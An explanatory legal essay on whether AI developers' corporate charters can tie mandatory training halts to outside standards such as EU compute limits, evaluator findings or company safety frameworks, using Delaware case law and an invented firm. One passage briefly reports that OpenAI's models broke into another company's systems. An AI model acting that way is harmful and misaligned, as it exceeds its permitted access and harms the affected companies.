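# Fixed or Updating References to Outside AI Standards in Corporate Charter Halt Triggers

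## What a charter halt trigger is and how it can refer to an outside standard

A corporate charter is the document that founders file with the state to create a corporation. It gives the corporation's name, purpose and classes of stock, along with any special rules the founders want directors to follow. Delaware, where most large listed American companies incorporate, calls it the certificate of incorporation. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware approved OpenAI's 30-page certificate on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Anyone can ask the state for a copy of a certificate, which is how Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, obtained Anthropic's (Willison 2026).

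OpenAI's corporate charter is a different document from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company publishes. In the OpenAI Charter, the company pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does. A group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee looked for that pledge in the company's corporate filings. They concluded, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that the pledge would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and that it was not there.

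Directors must act within the charter, which overrides any conflicting board resolution or company policy. For example, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state chose not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, records this provision. A charter rule also stays in force after the people who wrote it leave. A special class of Anthropic stock elects most of the company's directors, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the provisions on the company's public purpose would still bind those directors if the stock passed to a holder with no commitment to that purpose.

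Changing a charter normally takes a board resolution, a stockholder vote and a new filing with the state, and the charter itself can raise the vote required. An earlier Anthropic certificate, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required very large majorities to change certain governance provisions, including 85% of the votes on one route. Companies still amend their charters. In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison found. In the May 2026 version, quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the purpose ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

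### What a halt trigger would add

A halt trigger is a charter provision that requires the corporation to stop a stated activity, such as training a model, once a stated condition is met. If the condition is met during a training run, the directors must ensure that management stops the run, without weighing the halt against other interests. The run can't resume until the corporation meets the clause's terms for restarting or amends the charter.

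Developers' current provisions work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created in 2013. Their directors must weigh investors' returns together with a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This leaves much to their judgment, and experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing for the company's stock-market listing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to move together.

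OpenAI has something closer to a halt rule, though it is outside the charter. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can require protective measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's authority comes from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, and the California Attorney General's memorandum also calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the company to secure it. The committee has used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports in a later update that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice. But the members decide when to act, and no stated event obliges them to.

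A search found no halt trigger tied to an outside standard in published quotations and descriptions of OpenAI's certificate and Anthropic's successive certificates, or on the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). One may still exist, because the search did not cover the full text of the certificates or other developers' charters.

### Three kinds of outside standard

Drafters could write the condition for a halt trigger themselves, but they will often use an outside standard because other people already measure AI systems and set thresholds for them. An outside standard is a definition, figure, level or test that someone other than the charter's drafters writes and maintains, or that sits in a document outside the charter.

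The simplest kind is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and a charter could require the corporation to stop any run before it passes that number. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures how many operations hardware performs each second, so a charter that used it by mistake would limit computing speed instead of total compute.) A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers it as the condition for a pause, while granting that it is only an indirect proxy for danger.

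A capability level is tied more closely to the danger itself. Developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models grow more dangerous. A capability level is a named degree of dangerous ability in such a framework, at which stated safeguards are required. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached this level. A halt trigger could use the same level, but somebody has to judge when a model reaches it. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the level and concluded that it had only after running more tests, so the date on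 which such a trigger fires depends partly on when the company makes up its mind.

The third kind is a result published by an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A charter could require a halt when METR's estimate for one of the corporation's models passes, say, eight hours. Management would no longer make the judgment itself, though it could still influence it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company, under protocols that cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and disclosure periods. If a trigger depends on a published result from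 such an assessment, it may fire some time after the assessors know the result. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that tests for dangerous abilities miss the kinds of failure nobody has thought to test for.

A measure can also look like an outside standard but be of little use as one because outsiders cannot verify it. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the perplexity values OpenAI has published come from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. If a charter's halt trigger relied on such values, the directors would depend on management for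 the figures that determine whether the company must halt.

### Four ways to refer to a standard

Larkfield AI, Inc., an invented Delaware corporation that trains large models, illustrates the drafting choices. Its charter took effect on 1 January 2025. Its founders are choosing among three halt triggers and test each as though it had been in the charter from the start. The first would stop any training run that passes the compute figure in the EU's AI Act. The second would stop training when a model reaches the highest cyber level in Larkfield's own safety framework, which its managers write and can revise. The third would stop training when a named evaluator reports a result above a stated level.

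Whichever trigger they pick, they still have to decide how the charter will refer to the outside standard. The table shows four ways to do this, using the compute trigger as the example.

| Way of referring | Possible wording of the condition | Effect of a later change to the outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Copy its words into the charter | "a training run that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations" | None |
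| Cite a dated edition | "a training run that exceeds the figure in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act as that article stood on 1 January 2025" | None |
| Cite it as later amended | "a training run that exceeds the figure in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, as amended from time to time" | The trigger moves with it |
| Depend on a named body's determination | "a decision by the European Commission designating a model of the corporation as one with systemic risk" | The trigger follows the body's decision, whatever criteria it applies |

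Copying and citing a dated edition are both fixed references, which lawyers call static incorporation. If Larkfield copies the standard's words into its charter, an investor or a judge can read the whole trigger in one place, but the charter includes only what was copied. If it copies only a number of operations, for example, the charter leaves open whether operations used for later fine-tuning or for generating training data count toward the total. Citing a dated edition can bring in the surrounding definitions, if the drafter cites them too and someone keeps a copy of that edition after the publisher replaces it.

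The phrase "as amended from time to time" creates an updating reference, also called dynamic incorporation. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can revise the compute figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, does not need the full Parliament's approval. No court has ruled on a clause like Larkfield's, so it is an inference that a Delaware court would uphold it. If one did, the Commission could change what Larkfield's directors must do without a vote by anyone at Larkfield.

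When a trigger depends on a named body's determination, the charter states a question and names the body that answers it. The answer is yes or no, so the directors don't have to argue about measurement. The wording never changes, so a casual reader may think the clause is as fixed as a copied figure. But the body can adopt stricter or looser tests, or change its staff, and the trigger then shifts without an amendment to any text the charter cites. Delaware lawyers would treat the determination as an outside fact under section 102(d) of the state's corporation law, which lets a charter depend on facts beyond its own text, within limits that the Court of Chancery considered in *Seavitt v. N-able* (2024).

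Many real clauses do not clearly take either form. A clause that refers only to "the threshold in the EU AI Act", without a date or any mention of amendments, leaves a court to decide which version the drafters meant.

### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

A fixed reference can become outdated. Suppose Larkfield copied the figure of 10^25 FLOP into its charter. As training methods improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that such gains would soon leave any fixed threshold out of date. Larkfield could then train a model as capable as those its founders had meant to stop, using far less compute than the limit and without triggering a halt. Changing the number may not be enough to fix this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to provide for replacing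 the metric as well as its value, because compute itself may stop being the right thing to measure. A legislature can write that provision into the original statute, but Larkfield, with only a fixed figure in its charter, would need a stockholder vote for each change.

An updating reference carries the opposite risk, that someone else changes the standard, possibly the same managers the trigger is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level, and its current version dates from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, it commits the company to stop further development once a model reaches that level. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which lacks that commitment. On 18 August, after a preliminary finding that Astra might be at the Critical level, the company announced that it would update the Preparedness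 Framework. If OpenAI's charter had required a halt at "the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, as amended from time to time", its managers could have changed the trigger just as it was about to take effect.

That doesn't necessarily mean they would have weakened it. The update came after OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems, and the old text had never specified the safeguards a Critical model would need. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for seeing the gap but objected that the company had waited for an incident before acting. With Larkfield's own managers in charge of its framework, the founders would be accepting any rewrite in advance, whether it strengthened or weakened the framework.

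## Which outside references a Delaware charter may contain

Section 102(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* determines how far Larkfield's founders can tie their trigger to other people's standards. A charter provision may depend on "facts ascertainable" outside the charter, provided that the charter clearly and explicitly sets out how those facts operate on the provision. Facts include any event, such as a determination or action by any person or body, even the corporation itself. A few provisions can't depend on outside facts, among them the corporation's name, its number of shares, any end date for its existence and any clause that protects directors from paying damages. A halt trigger isn't one of these exceptions, but drafters probably could not make the corporation dissolve, or its directors lose their protection from damages, when an evaluator reports a dangerous result.

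The statute does not address what happens when something the charter refers to later changes, or who may change it. In July 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, became the first court in the state to decide whether a charter could incorporate a private contract by reference. That dispute did not involve AI.

### The N-able decision

SolarWinds spun off N-able, an information technology company, in July 2021. Before the spin-off, the two private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, signed an agreement requiring N-able to get their consent to sell itself, borrow more than $300 million or replace its chief executive, among other things. Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute gives such decisions to the board unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and neither contained these consent requirements. But three provisions of N-able's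 charter, on the size of the board, vacancies and the removal of directors, applied "subject to" rights under the agreement. When a stockholder sued, N-able argued that those two words had brought the agreement's terms into the charter.

Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.*, rejected the argument. He started from the word "facts". A legal dictionary defines a fact as something that actually exists, or an event or circumstance, and a provision as a clause in a statute, contract or other legal instrument. Section 102(d) therefore lets a charter take specific inputs from outside and apply its own rules to them, but not import the rules themselves. Laster found the same pattern in preferred stock law. A board with power to create a new series of shares must set out their terms in a document that becomes part of the charter, and can't just point to an outside document.

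He then turned to public notice. A corporation files its charter with the state so that anyone can find out what it may do and who controls it. A private company doesn't have to publish its governance agreements. Its stockholders can demand copies, but they would first have to suspect that an agreement existed, and they would have to keep asking because the parties could amend it at any time. N-able replied that a listed company files such agreements publicly. Laster answered that "publicizing a statutory violation does not cure a statutory violation."

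The judge also relied on the requirement of a stockholder vote. Under section 242, the board must recommend a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it. If the agreement were part of the charter, N-able and its two investors could amend the charter by amending their agreement, without a vote by anyone else. They had practically done so already in December 2021, when they changed the agreement's nomination rights and the conditions for the investors' consent.

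Laster's last reason was that Delaware exercises state power when it issues a charter, much as it does when it enacts a statute, and its legislature can't delegate the power to make law to private parties. He quoted an older Delaware rule, useful for AI triggers, that the legislature must declare the policy and fix the principles, but another body may find the facts to which they apply. His delegation argument is the easiest of his reasons to dispute. A charter is also a contract between the corporation and its stockholders, as he acknowledged, and people who sign contracts often agree to accept someone else's later decisions.

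### Where facts shade into provisions

Laster admitted that the line between facts and provisions "can involve close questions." He cited Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech (2023), where a company's bylaws borrowed the definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. Federal authorities can amend those definitions, so the bylaws had technically incorporated an outside standard that could change. Nobody in the case objected. Laster distinguished the definitions from N-able's agreement because they were in a government regulation, which the parties to a private contract could not revise at will. He compared the bylaws' use of them to section 394, which makes the Delaware corporation statute, with all its later amendments, part of every Delaware charter.

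The comparison is limited because Delaware's legislature wrote section 394, whereas a company that cites a federal rule makes a private choice. The AIM provision was also a bylaw, which is easier to change than a charter, and Laster did not need to rule on it to decide N-able's case. His comments show how he would probably approach an updating reference to a public rule, but they don't bind other judges.

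N-able relied on two cases in which courts had accepted references to private contracts. In Colon v. Bumble (2023), the dating app company's charter gave ten votes to each share held by a "Principal Stockholder", defined as a party to an outside contract. Laster accepted this reference because the charter used the contract only to identify people. The charter itself stated the number of votes and how it depended on the holder's identity.

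Laster conceded that the second case, In re Bicoastal (1991), helped N-able more. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld preferred stock terms that barred the company from redeeming the shares if doing so would break a covenant in any of its contracts. On Laster's reading, the bar depended on a single yes-or-no fact, whether redemption would breach a contract, and the charter did not incorporate the contracts themselves.

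Yet the company could presumably sign a new loan agreement that prohibited redemption, and the answer would change without a stockholder vote. So a reference can't be invalid merely because insiders can affect the answer. The difference seems to be that in Bicoastal the charter contained the whole rule, and the contracts only determined whether it applied. That distinction is awkward for drafters and judges, because almost any borrowed definition can be rephrased as a yes-or-no question. The answer to "Has the model reached the level that the company's framework calls Critical?" depends on a definition that the company can rewrite, even though the question looks factual. A court that took Laster's reasons seriously would probably look past the phrasing and ask who controls the answer.

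### The ruling's standing in 2026

A search found no appeal ruling in the N-able case. The last reported step is a 2 December 2024 decision on legal fees, in which the court cut a $4 million request by $1.7 million (Montgomery, 2024, *Chancery OKs Pruned $2.3M Fee For Info Tech Co. Suit*).

Before Laster ruled, Delaware's legislature had already passed Section 122(18) in response to the Court of Chancery's earlier decision against a similar agreement in Moelis. The section, in force since 1 August 2024, lets corporations make governance agreements like N-able's without putting the terms in the charter, though it did not apply to cases already pending. The law firms Paul, Weiss and Potter Anderson both conclude that it leaves the ruling on charter references intact. The section does let Larkfield promise an investor by contract that it will halt training, using whatever updating definition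 the two accept. But they could also agree to weaken or cancel that promise, so it would protect the founders less than a charter provision would.

A more recent change concerns what happens to a defective clause. Laster called N-able's references to the agreement "nullities". In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on the appeal in Moelis, which concerned a company's agreement with its founder. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the court rejected the challenge as too late, because the stockholder had sued nine years after the agreement was signed, and did not decide whether the terms were valid. To reach that ruling, the court had to decide whether the defect made the agreement void or voidable. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), an act is void, and nothing can save it, if the company had no lawful means of reaching the same result.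 If the company had a lawful means but chose an unlawful one, the act is voidable. A later opinion on the Delaware Courts website adds that a voidable act is provisionally effective, and that the company can defend it or repair it, for instance by ratification.

CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that the same test should cover a bylaw that conflicts with the charter, since the company could have amended the charter first. Applying the test to a defective reference inside a charter is a further inference. If it does apply, the result depends largely on how a court describes Larkfield's aim. If the aim was to halt at the level its framework defined on the day of adoption, the defect would be voidable, because the company could lawfully have copied that definition into the charter. Directors would then have to obey the trigger until a court set it aside. If the aim was to halt at whatever level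 managers define later, then on Laster's reasoning no charter could do that, and the clause would be void from the start. Larkfield could reply that section 102(d) would have let it reach much the same result lawfully by making the trigger depend on its own determinations.

### Five references in Larkfield's charter

No court has ruled on a halt trigger, so the assessments in this table are inferences from the statute and from Laster's reasoning.

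| Reference in the charter | Who can change what it means | Likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| The compute figure in the EU AI Act, as amended | EU institutions | Probably valid |
| An evaluator's yes-or-no finding | The evaluator, by changing its tests | Valid if the charter states the question and the consequence |
| An evaluator's definition, as amended | The evaluator | Open |
| The company's own safety framework, as amended | Management | Probably invalid |
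| A dated edition of a private document | Nobody | Doubtful unless the filed charter contains the text |

A reference to a statute or regulation as amended is the case closest to the securities definition in AIM. The EU publishes the AI Act, so anyone can look up the current figure, and Larkfield can't revise it. Paul, Weiss reads the court as having no objection to references to laws and regulations. Stark (2024), in *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*, concludes only that the court left open the possibility that such a reference is valid. Stark's reading fits the opinion better, since nobody in AIM had raised the question.

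Referring to an EU figure also goes a step further than referring to a federal one, because Laster's comparison with section 394 rested on Delaware's own law. The delegation argument doesn't distinguish the two, since taken literally it would bar an updating reference to any rule the Delaware legislature doesn't control, including the federal definition Laster was willing to accept. He seems to have cared more that the people bound by the rule could not rewrite it, and that is as true of an EU regulation as of an American one.

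An evaluator's yes-or-no finding has the firmest support, because section 102(d) expressly counts a determination by "any person or body" as a fact. If Larkfield's trigger were a METR time horizon above eight hours, the charter would set the policy of stopping at that threshold, and METR would determine whether a model had crossed it. The delegation rule that Laster quoted divides the roles in the same way.

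The legal support for a reference weakens as the question left to the outside body gets broader. If the charter required a halt whenever METR decided that further training was unwise, METR would be setting the policy as well as finding the fact. The statute's wording would still cover its decision, but an opponent could cite the delegation rule against it. METR might also replace its test tasks and get a different estimate for the same model. That probably wouldn't invalidate the reference, because Section 102(d) requires the charter to explain how a fact operates on the provision but doesn't require the body to always reach its determination in the same way. Laster had no reason to consider this point, however.

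**An evaluator's definition as amended.** Suppose the charter requires a halt when a model is capable of "autonomous replication", as an evaluator defines the term from time to time, and leaves the directors to apply the definition. The definition looks like a provision because it determines what the directors must do, and a private body can change it without a vote. But the evaluator has no stake in Larkfield, it may publish its definitions, and neither the directors nor any favoured stockholder can alter them. An evaluator's technical guide is also not obviously a "legal instrument", the phrase in the dictionary definition that Laster used. His reasons support both conclusions, and a cautious lawyer would not advise a company to rely on this clause.

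The evaluator's relationship with the company could determine whether the reference is allowed. If Larkfield brought the evaluator inside the company, as OpenAI has arranged to do, and their contract contained the definition, the two could change the trigger by amending that contract, which is very close to what N-able and its investors could do. A drafter can avoid most of this problem by having the evaluator apply its current definition and report a finding, although the evaluator would have just as much influence over the trigger as before.

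**The company's own framework as amended.** The statute supports this reference, but the ruling weighs against it. Section 102(d) lists the corporation among the bodies whose determinations and actions count as facts. A company defending the reference would argue that adopting a new version of its framework is an action by the corporation, and that the charter clearly explains the effect by providing that the trigger follows the latest version. It could add that the framework, unlike N-able's agreement, gives no special power to favoured investors and that the company publishes every version.

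But this argument would have worked for N-able too, because amending a stockholders' agreement is also an action by the corporation, together with the investors who sign it. If writing new rules counted as a fact, there would be no distinction between facts and provisions. The objection about the stockholder vote is stronger at Larkfield than it was at N-able, because N-able needed its investors' agreement to change the document, while Larkfield's managers could rewrite the framework on their own. Publishing the new version would tell stockholders about the change without giving them a vote.

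The two can be reconciled if the corporation may determine whether the charter's test is met but may not rewrite the test. For example, the charter could define the dangerous capability itself and require a halt when the board, or a committee of it, determines that a model has it. The directors would still have a lot of influence, because they could decide slowly or read the evidence generously, but they would be applying a definition the stockholders had approved. This reading is an inference, since Laster did not discuss how far a corporation's own determinations can go. A lawyer for Larkfield could fairly point out that the legislature included the words "including the corporation" for a reason.

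A drafter should also consider what would be left of the clause if a court struck out the reference. In N-able, the court ignored the words "subject to" the agreement, and the rest of each provision still made sense without them. But a halt trigger that depends on "the highest cyber level in the company's safety framework" would have no condition without the reference. The directors would then have no duty to stop, unless the court applied the version of the framework in force when the clause was adopted.

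**A dated edition of a private document.** Citing a dated edition removes the objection about the stockholder vote and most of the objection about delegation, because stockholders can read the text before they approve the charter and nobody can change it afterwards. Two objections remain even when the document can't change. Laster held that a charter's operative provisions "must appear in the certificate", and the public may not have notice of the charter's terms. If Larkfield's charter cites version 2 of an evaluator's protocol and the evaluator later takes it off its website, someone who gets the charter from the state can't tell what the trigger means.

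One could reasonably argue that a single definition that helps decide whether a halt is due is much more like an input than the full set of veto and nomination rights N-able was trying to import. Laster's concession about close questions leaves room for that view. But Larkfield doesn't need to test it, because it can copy the relevant text into the charter, or attach the text and file the two together. There is much less doubt about whether a charter may refer to a dated edition of a statute, which stays on the public record and which private parties can't alter.

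### How other American jurisdictions handle outside documents

Many American jurisdictions base their corporate law on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for legislatures, and some have adopted its rule on outside facts. The D.C. Code's *Reference to extrinsic facts in plans or filed documents* and the New Hampshire General Court's *Requirements for Documents; Extrinsic Facts* contain nearly identical versions. Both apply where another part of the corporation statute lets a filed document, such as a charter, depend on outside facts, and both require those facts to be "objectively ascertainable". But they also list the terms of any agreement or document as permissible facts, even when the corporation is a party to the agreement. Laster's textual argument, that Delaware's statute mentions facts but not agreements, would therefore fail there.

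The corporation must publicly file the outside fact if people can't find it in published financial data or a public record, or if the corporation hasn't told the affected shareholders about it. Both statutes join these conditions with "or", so on a literal reading either one is enough to require a filing. The filing is a charter amendment that states the fact, and the corporation must make it promptly when the fact is first known and again whenever the fact changes. Neither the board nor the shareholders vote on the filing, because the law treats their approval of the original document as approval of the update.

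If Larkfield were a New Hampshire corporation, its charter could probably refer to its safety framework as amended. A framework on a company website is unlikely to count as a public record, so each rewrite of the highest cyber level would probably lead to a filing with the state. Investors, journalists and regulators could then see when management had weakened the trigger. The Model Act rule thus addresses Laster's concern about public notice, but stockholders still couldn't vote to block the change.

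California's statute, reproduced on Public.law, lets certain charter provisions depend on outside facts if the charter clearly and expressly explains how they operate. When the charter does this by referring to an agreement or similar document, the corporation must keep a copy of that document and all its amendments at its main office, and must send shareholders a free copy if they ask in writing. This is useful for fixed references as well as updating ones, since the company must keep the old text even after the publisher withdraws it. But the company has to provide copies only to shareholders, so the public has no right to one.

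California also requires shareholders to approve some amendments to a referenced document if it is an agreement to which the corporation is a party. These include amendments that would materially change the rights of a class of shares, along with a few other listed kinds. A safety framework is a company policy, not an agreement, and raising the level at which training must stop may not alter the rights of any share. The vote would therefore probably not protect Larkfield's stockholders from a weaker framework, even though California's rule is closer than the Model Act to Laster's view that stockholders should have a say.

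A Delaware charter can adopt some of these protections voluntarily. It could require directors to keep every version of an outside standard and send stockholders each new one, which would help with a reference that is already valid, such as one to the EU's compute figure. But it can't adopt the Model Act's provision for updates without a vote. In a decision that Laster cited, the Court of Chancery held that companies must follow section 242's steps precisely and that a charter can't alter them.

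## How courts read a reference that does not say whether it updates

Suppose Larkfield's charter refers to "a covered model as defined in" a named statute, with neither a date nor the words "as amended", and the legislature later changes the definition. American judges often have to choose between versions when one statute refers to another, and they use a presumption called the reference canon. When a statute refers to a general subject, judges apply the law on that subject as it stands when the question comes up. When it cites another statute by title or section number, they apply the cited text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted and ignore later amendments.

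### The canon in the U.S. Supreme Court

In 1945 Congress gave international organisations such as the World Bank the "same immunity from suit" that foreign governments enjoy. Foreign governments then had almost complete immunity in American courts. In 1952 the State Department stopped supporting immunity for foreign governments' commercial dealings, and Congress wrote that narrower rule into law in 1976. Indian farmers and fishermen later sued the International Finance Corporation, which had lent $450 million for a power plant that they blamed for polluting their land and water. The corporation claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

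In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, 7–1, the claim that a 1945 statute giving international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments froze that immunity at its 1945 level. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) read "same as" to link the two immunities permanently. He observed that Congress could have granted "absolute immunity" or named a date, as it did in a 1992 energy statute. He then confirmed his reading with the canon that a reference to a general body of law updates as that law changes, while a reference to a numbered section does not. The 1945 statute referred to a whole body of law.

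Breyer (2019), dissenting in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, thought that neither the words nor the canon could settle the matter. He pointed out that the court had given "contracts of employment" in a 1925 statute its 1925 meaning, but had let the meaning of "restraint of trade" in the main antitrust statute develop over time. He called a canon "at most a rule of thumb" and looked to each law's purpose. In 1945 Congress wanted to honour promises of broad immunity to new bodies such as the United Nations. Some of them, including the UN's relief agency, had to buy goods and transport by contract to do their work. An immunity that later shrank to exclude commercial dealings would have defeated that aim, so he read the reference as fixed.

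Five years later the justices had to interpret a reference to a numbered section. A federal statute sets a 15-year minimum sentence for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for serious drug offences. The drug must be a controlled substance "as defined in section 102" of the Controlled Substances Act. That section refers to lists of drugs that the Attorney General must update every year. Justin Brown had Pennsylvania convictions for marijuana, and Eugene Jackson had Florida convictions for cocaine. After those convictions, Congress exempted some hemp from the federal definition of marijuana, and the government removed a cocaine derivative used to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the lists. Judges compare the legal definitions and disregard what the defendant actually sold, so even a tiny exemption could stop an old conviction from counting toward the minimum sentence.

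In *Brown v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided which version of a federal drug list applied to defendants with earlier drug convictions who were being sentenced for gun offences. Brown argued for the list in force when he was sentenced, Jackson for the list in force when he committed his gun offence, and the government for the list in force at the time of the earlier drug crime. The government won by six votes to three. Jackson had relied on the canon's rule for general references, but Justice Alito answered that a citation to section 102 was plainly specific, so the canon weighed against Jackson.

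But the majority did not use the 1986 lists, which the canon prescribes for a specific reference because Congress added the citation that year. No judge or party proposed using them. The majority relied instead on context, precedent and purpose, reasoning that the statute treats a person's record as evidence of how dangerous he is, so the list in force when he committed the earlier crime applies.

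A simple argument, which the majority did not offer, reconciles this with the canon. Section 102 defined a controlled substance as anything on the lists, so a judge could freeze that definition and still have to consult the current lists. The same could happen to Larkfield if its charter cites a statute that defines a covered model as one trained with more compute than "the figure the agency sets each year". A judge who froze the statute's words might still have to apply the agency's latest figure.

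### The case for reading every reference as updating

Hartnett, in *Repairing the Reference Canon* (2025), argues that American courts should drop the rule for specific references, at least within the United States Code (the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject) and the federal rules of procedure. He is a law professor who also works for the committee that drafts the federal appellate rules, and he acknowledges that this gives him a special interest in the question. Those rules are full of references to one another, and they could not work together if each reference were frozen at its own date.

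He traces the old rule to the way statutes were published. Before 1875 American judges had no official code, only volumes of statutes in order of enactment. A judge who came across a reference to an 1815 law could look it up in the 1815 volume, but tracing every later amendment would have been much harder. The first edition of the leading treatise on statutory interpretation, published in 1891, presented all references as fixed. The distinction between specific and general references appeared only in the second edition, in 1904.

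Hartnett then considers why a drafter would refer to another law instead of copying it. One reason is to save effort, which would suggest a fixed reference, since the drafter wanted exactly those words. The other is to make the two laws work together, now and later, which calls for an updating reference. Copying used to be laborious but now takes a few clicks, so a drafter who still chooses to refer probably wants the later changes, and one who doesn't can easily write "as it now exists". Hartnett also finds support in a well-known guide to interpretation by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, which leaves out the reference canon and proposes that a reference to a statutory definition carries a "silent gloss" accepting later amendments.

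His proposal needs two extra rules, because legislatures often forget who has referred to a provision. If a legislature repeals the provision, judges should use the last version in force. If it renumbers the provision, judges should follow it to its new place.

The argument about effort also applies to a charter. Copying a compute figure takes seconds, so an investor could reasonably think that founders who cited a statute wanted more than its current number. But Hartnett's strongest argument is that readers now consult federal law as one integrated text, which official editors keep up to date. No editor maintains Larkfield's charter and an AI statute together, and legislators who amend the statute won't check how the change affects Larkfield.

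### Whether the canon carries over to a charter

Delaware courts read a charter as a contract, so a presumption about how legislatures write does not bind them. They may still find it persuasive, because the Delaware Supreme Court accepted in Hibbert v. Hollywood Park (1983) that judges may use the rules for interpreting statutes and contracts when they read charters and bylaws. The Delaware decisions discussed earlier don't settle whether an outside reference updates. Laster's comments on the federal definitions in AIM's bylaws fit an updating reading, but nobody had argued about which version applied.

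Two features of Delaware law favour a fixed reading. First, an updating reading would let a legislature change the charter's effect without a stockholder vote. Second, when Delaware's legislators made their corporation statute part of every charter, they expressly mentioned later amendments. Larkfield's founders could have used similar words but didn't. An opponent could reply, as Roberts did in Jam, that the founders could just as easily have named a date.

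Validity also affects how a judge reads the reference. An updating reference to Larkfield's own safety framework is probably invalid, so a judge who wanted to save such a clause would have a reason to read it as fixed. A reference to a public statute is probably valid under either reading, so validity does little to help the judge choose between them.

Readers with a technical background may assume something different. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules of the two main international standards bodies, a dated reference means only the edition cited, and an undated one means the latest edition, including any amendments. Standards writers must date a reference to a particular clause or table, because its number may change in the next edition. If Larkfield's charter cited "ISO/IEC 42001", a standard for managing AI systems, without its year of 2023, an engineer would probably expect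 the latest edition to apply. A lawyer who extended the reference canon to the charter would expect the 2023 edition, since the charter names a specific document. The Directives govern the standards bodies' own texts, so they would be at most evidence of what the charter's drafters meant.

A carelessly worded reference may fail to make an outside document part of a contract at all. Adams Drafting's *Language to Use When Making an Ancillary Document Part of a Contract* describes a 2006 Florida appeal over a contract that was "subject to" terms posted at a web address. One party tried to enforce an arbitration clause in those terms, but the court refused because the words "subject to" alone did not make the terms part of the contract. The article says the court may have been too fussy, but advises drafters to write that the outside document "constitutes part of this agreement". The court did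 not need to consider later versions of the terms, but a web address does raise that problem because it normally leads only to the latest version posted.

### When the measure itself disappears: BNY Mellon v LBG Capital

A regulator may also abandon a measure, which is harder for a drafter to handle than a changed number. The UK Supreme Court's *BNY Mellon Corporate Trustee Services Limited v LBG Capital No 1 Plc* (2016) concerned a contract that used both a fixed and an updating definition. In 2009 Lloyds Banking Group needed capital and issued £8.3 billion of notes, which paid about 10.3% interest a year on average and fell due between 2019 and 2032. The notes would convert into Lloyds shares if the bank's Core Tier 1 ratio fell below 5%. This ratio compared the bank's strongest capital, mainly shares and retained profits, with its assets weighted for risk. The regulator expected banks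 to keep it at 4% or more even in a stress test, which models a hypothetical crisis. The notes were therefore meant to convert just before the bank reached that minimum.

Lloyds could repay the notes early if a change in the regulator's requirements meant that the notes ceased "to be taken into account" in a stress test of the Core Tier 1 ratio. The drafters defined Core Tier 1 Capital as the regulator defined and applied it on 1 May 2009, but in the same clause they gave two other kinds of capital the meaning the regulator used "from time to time".

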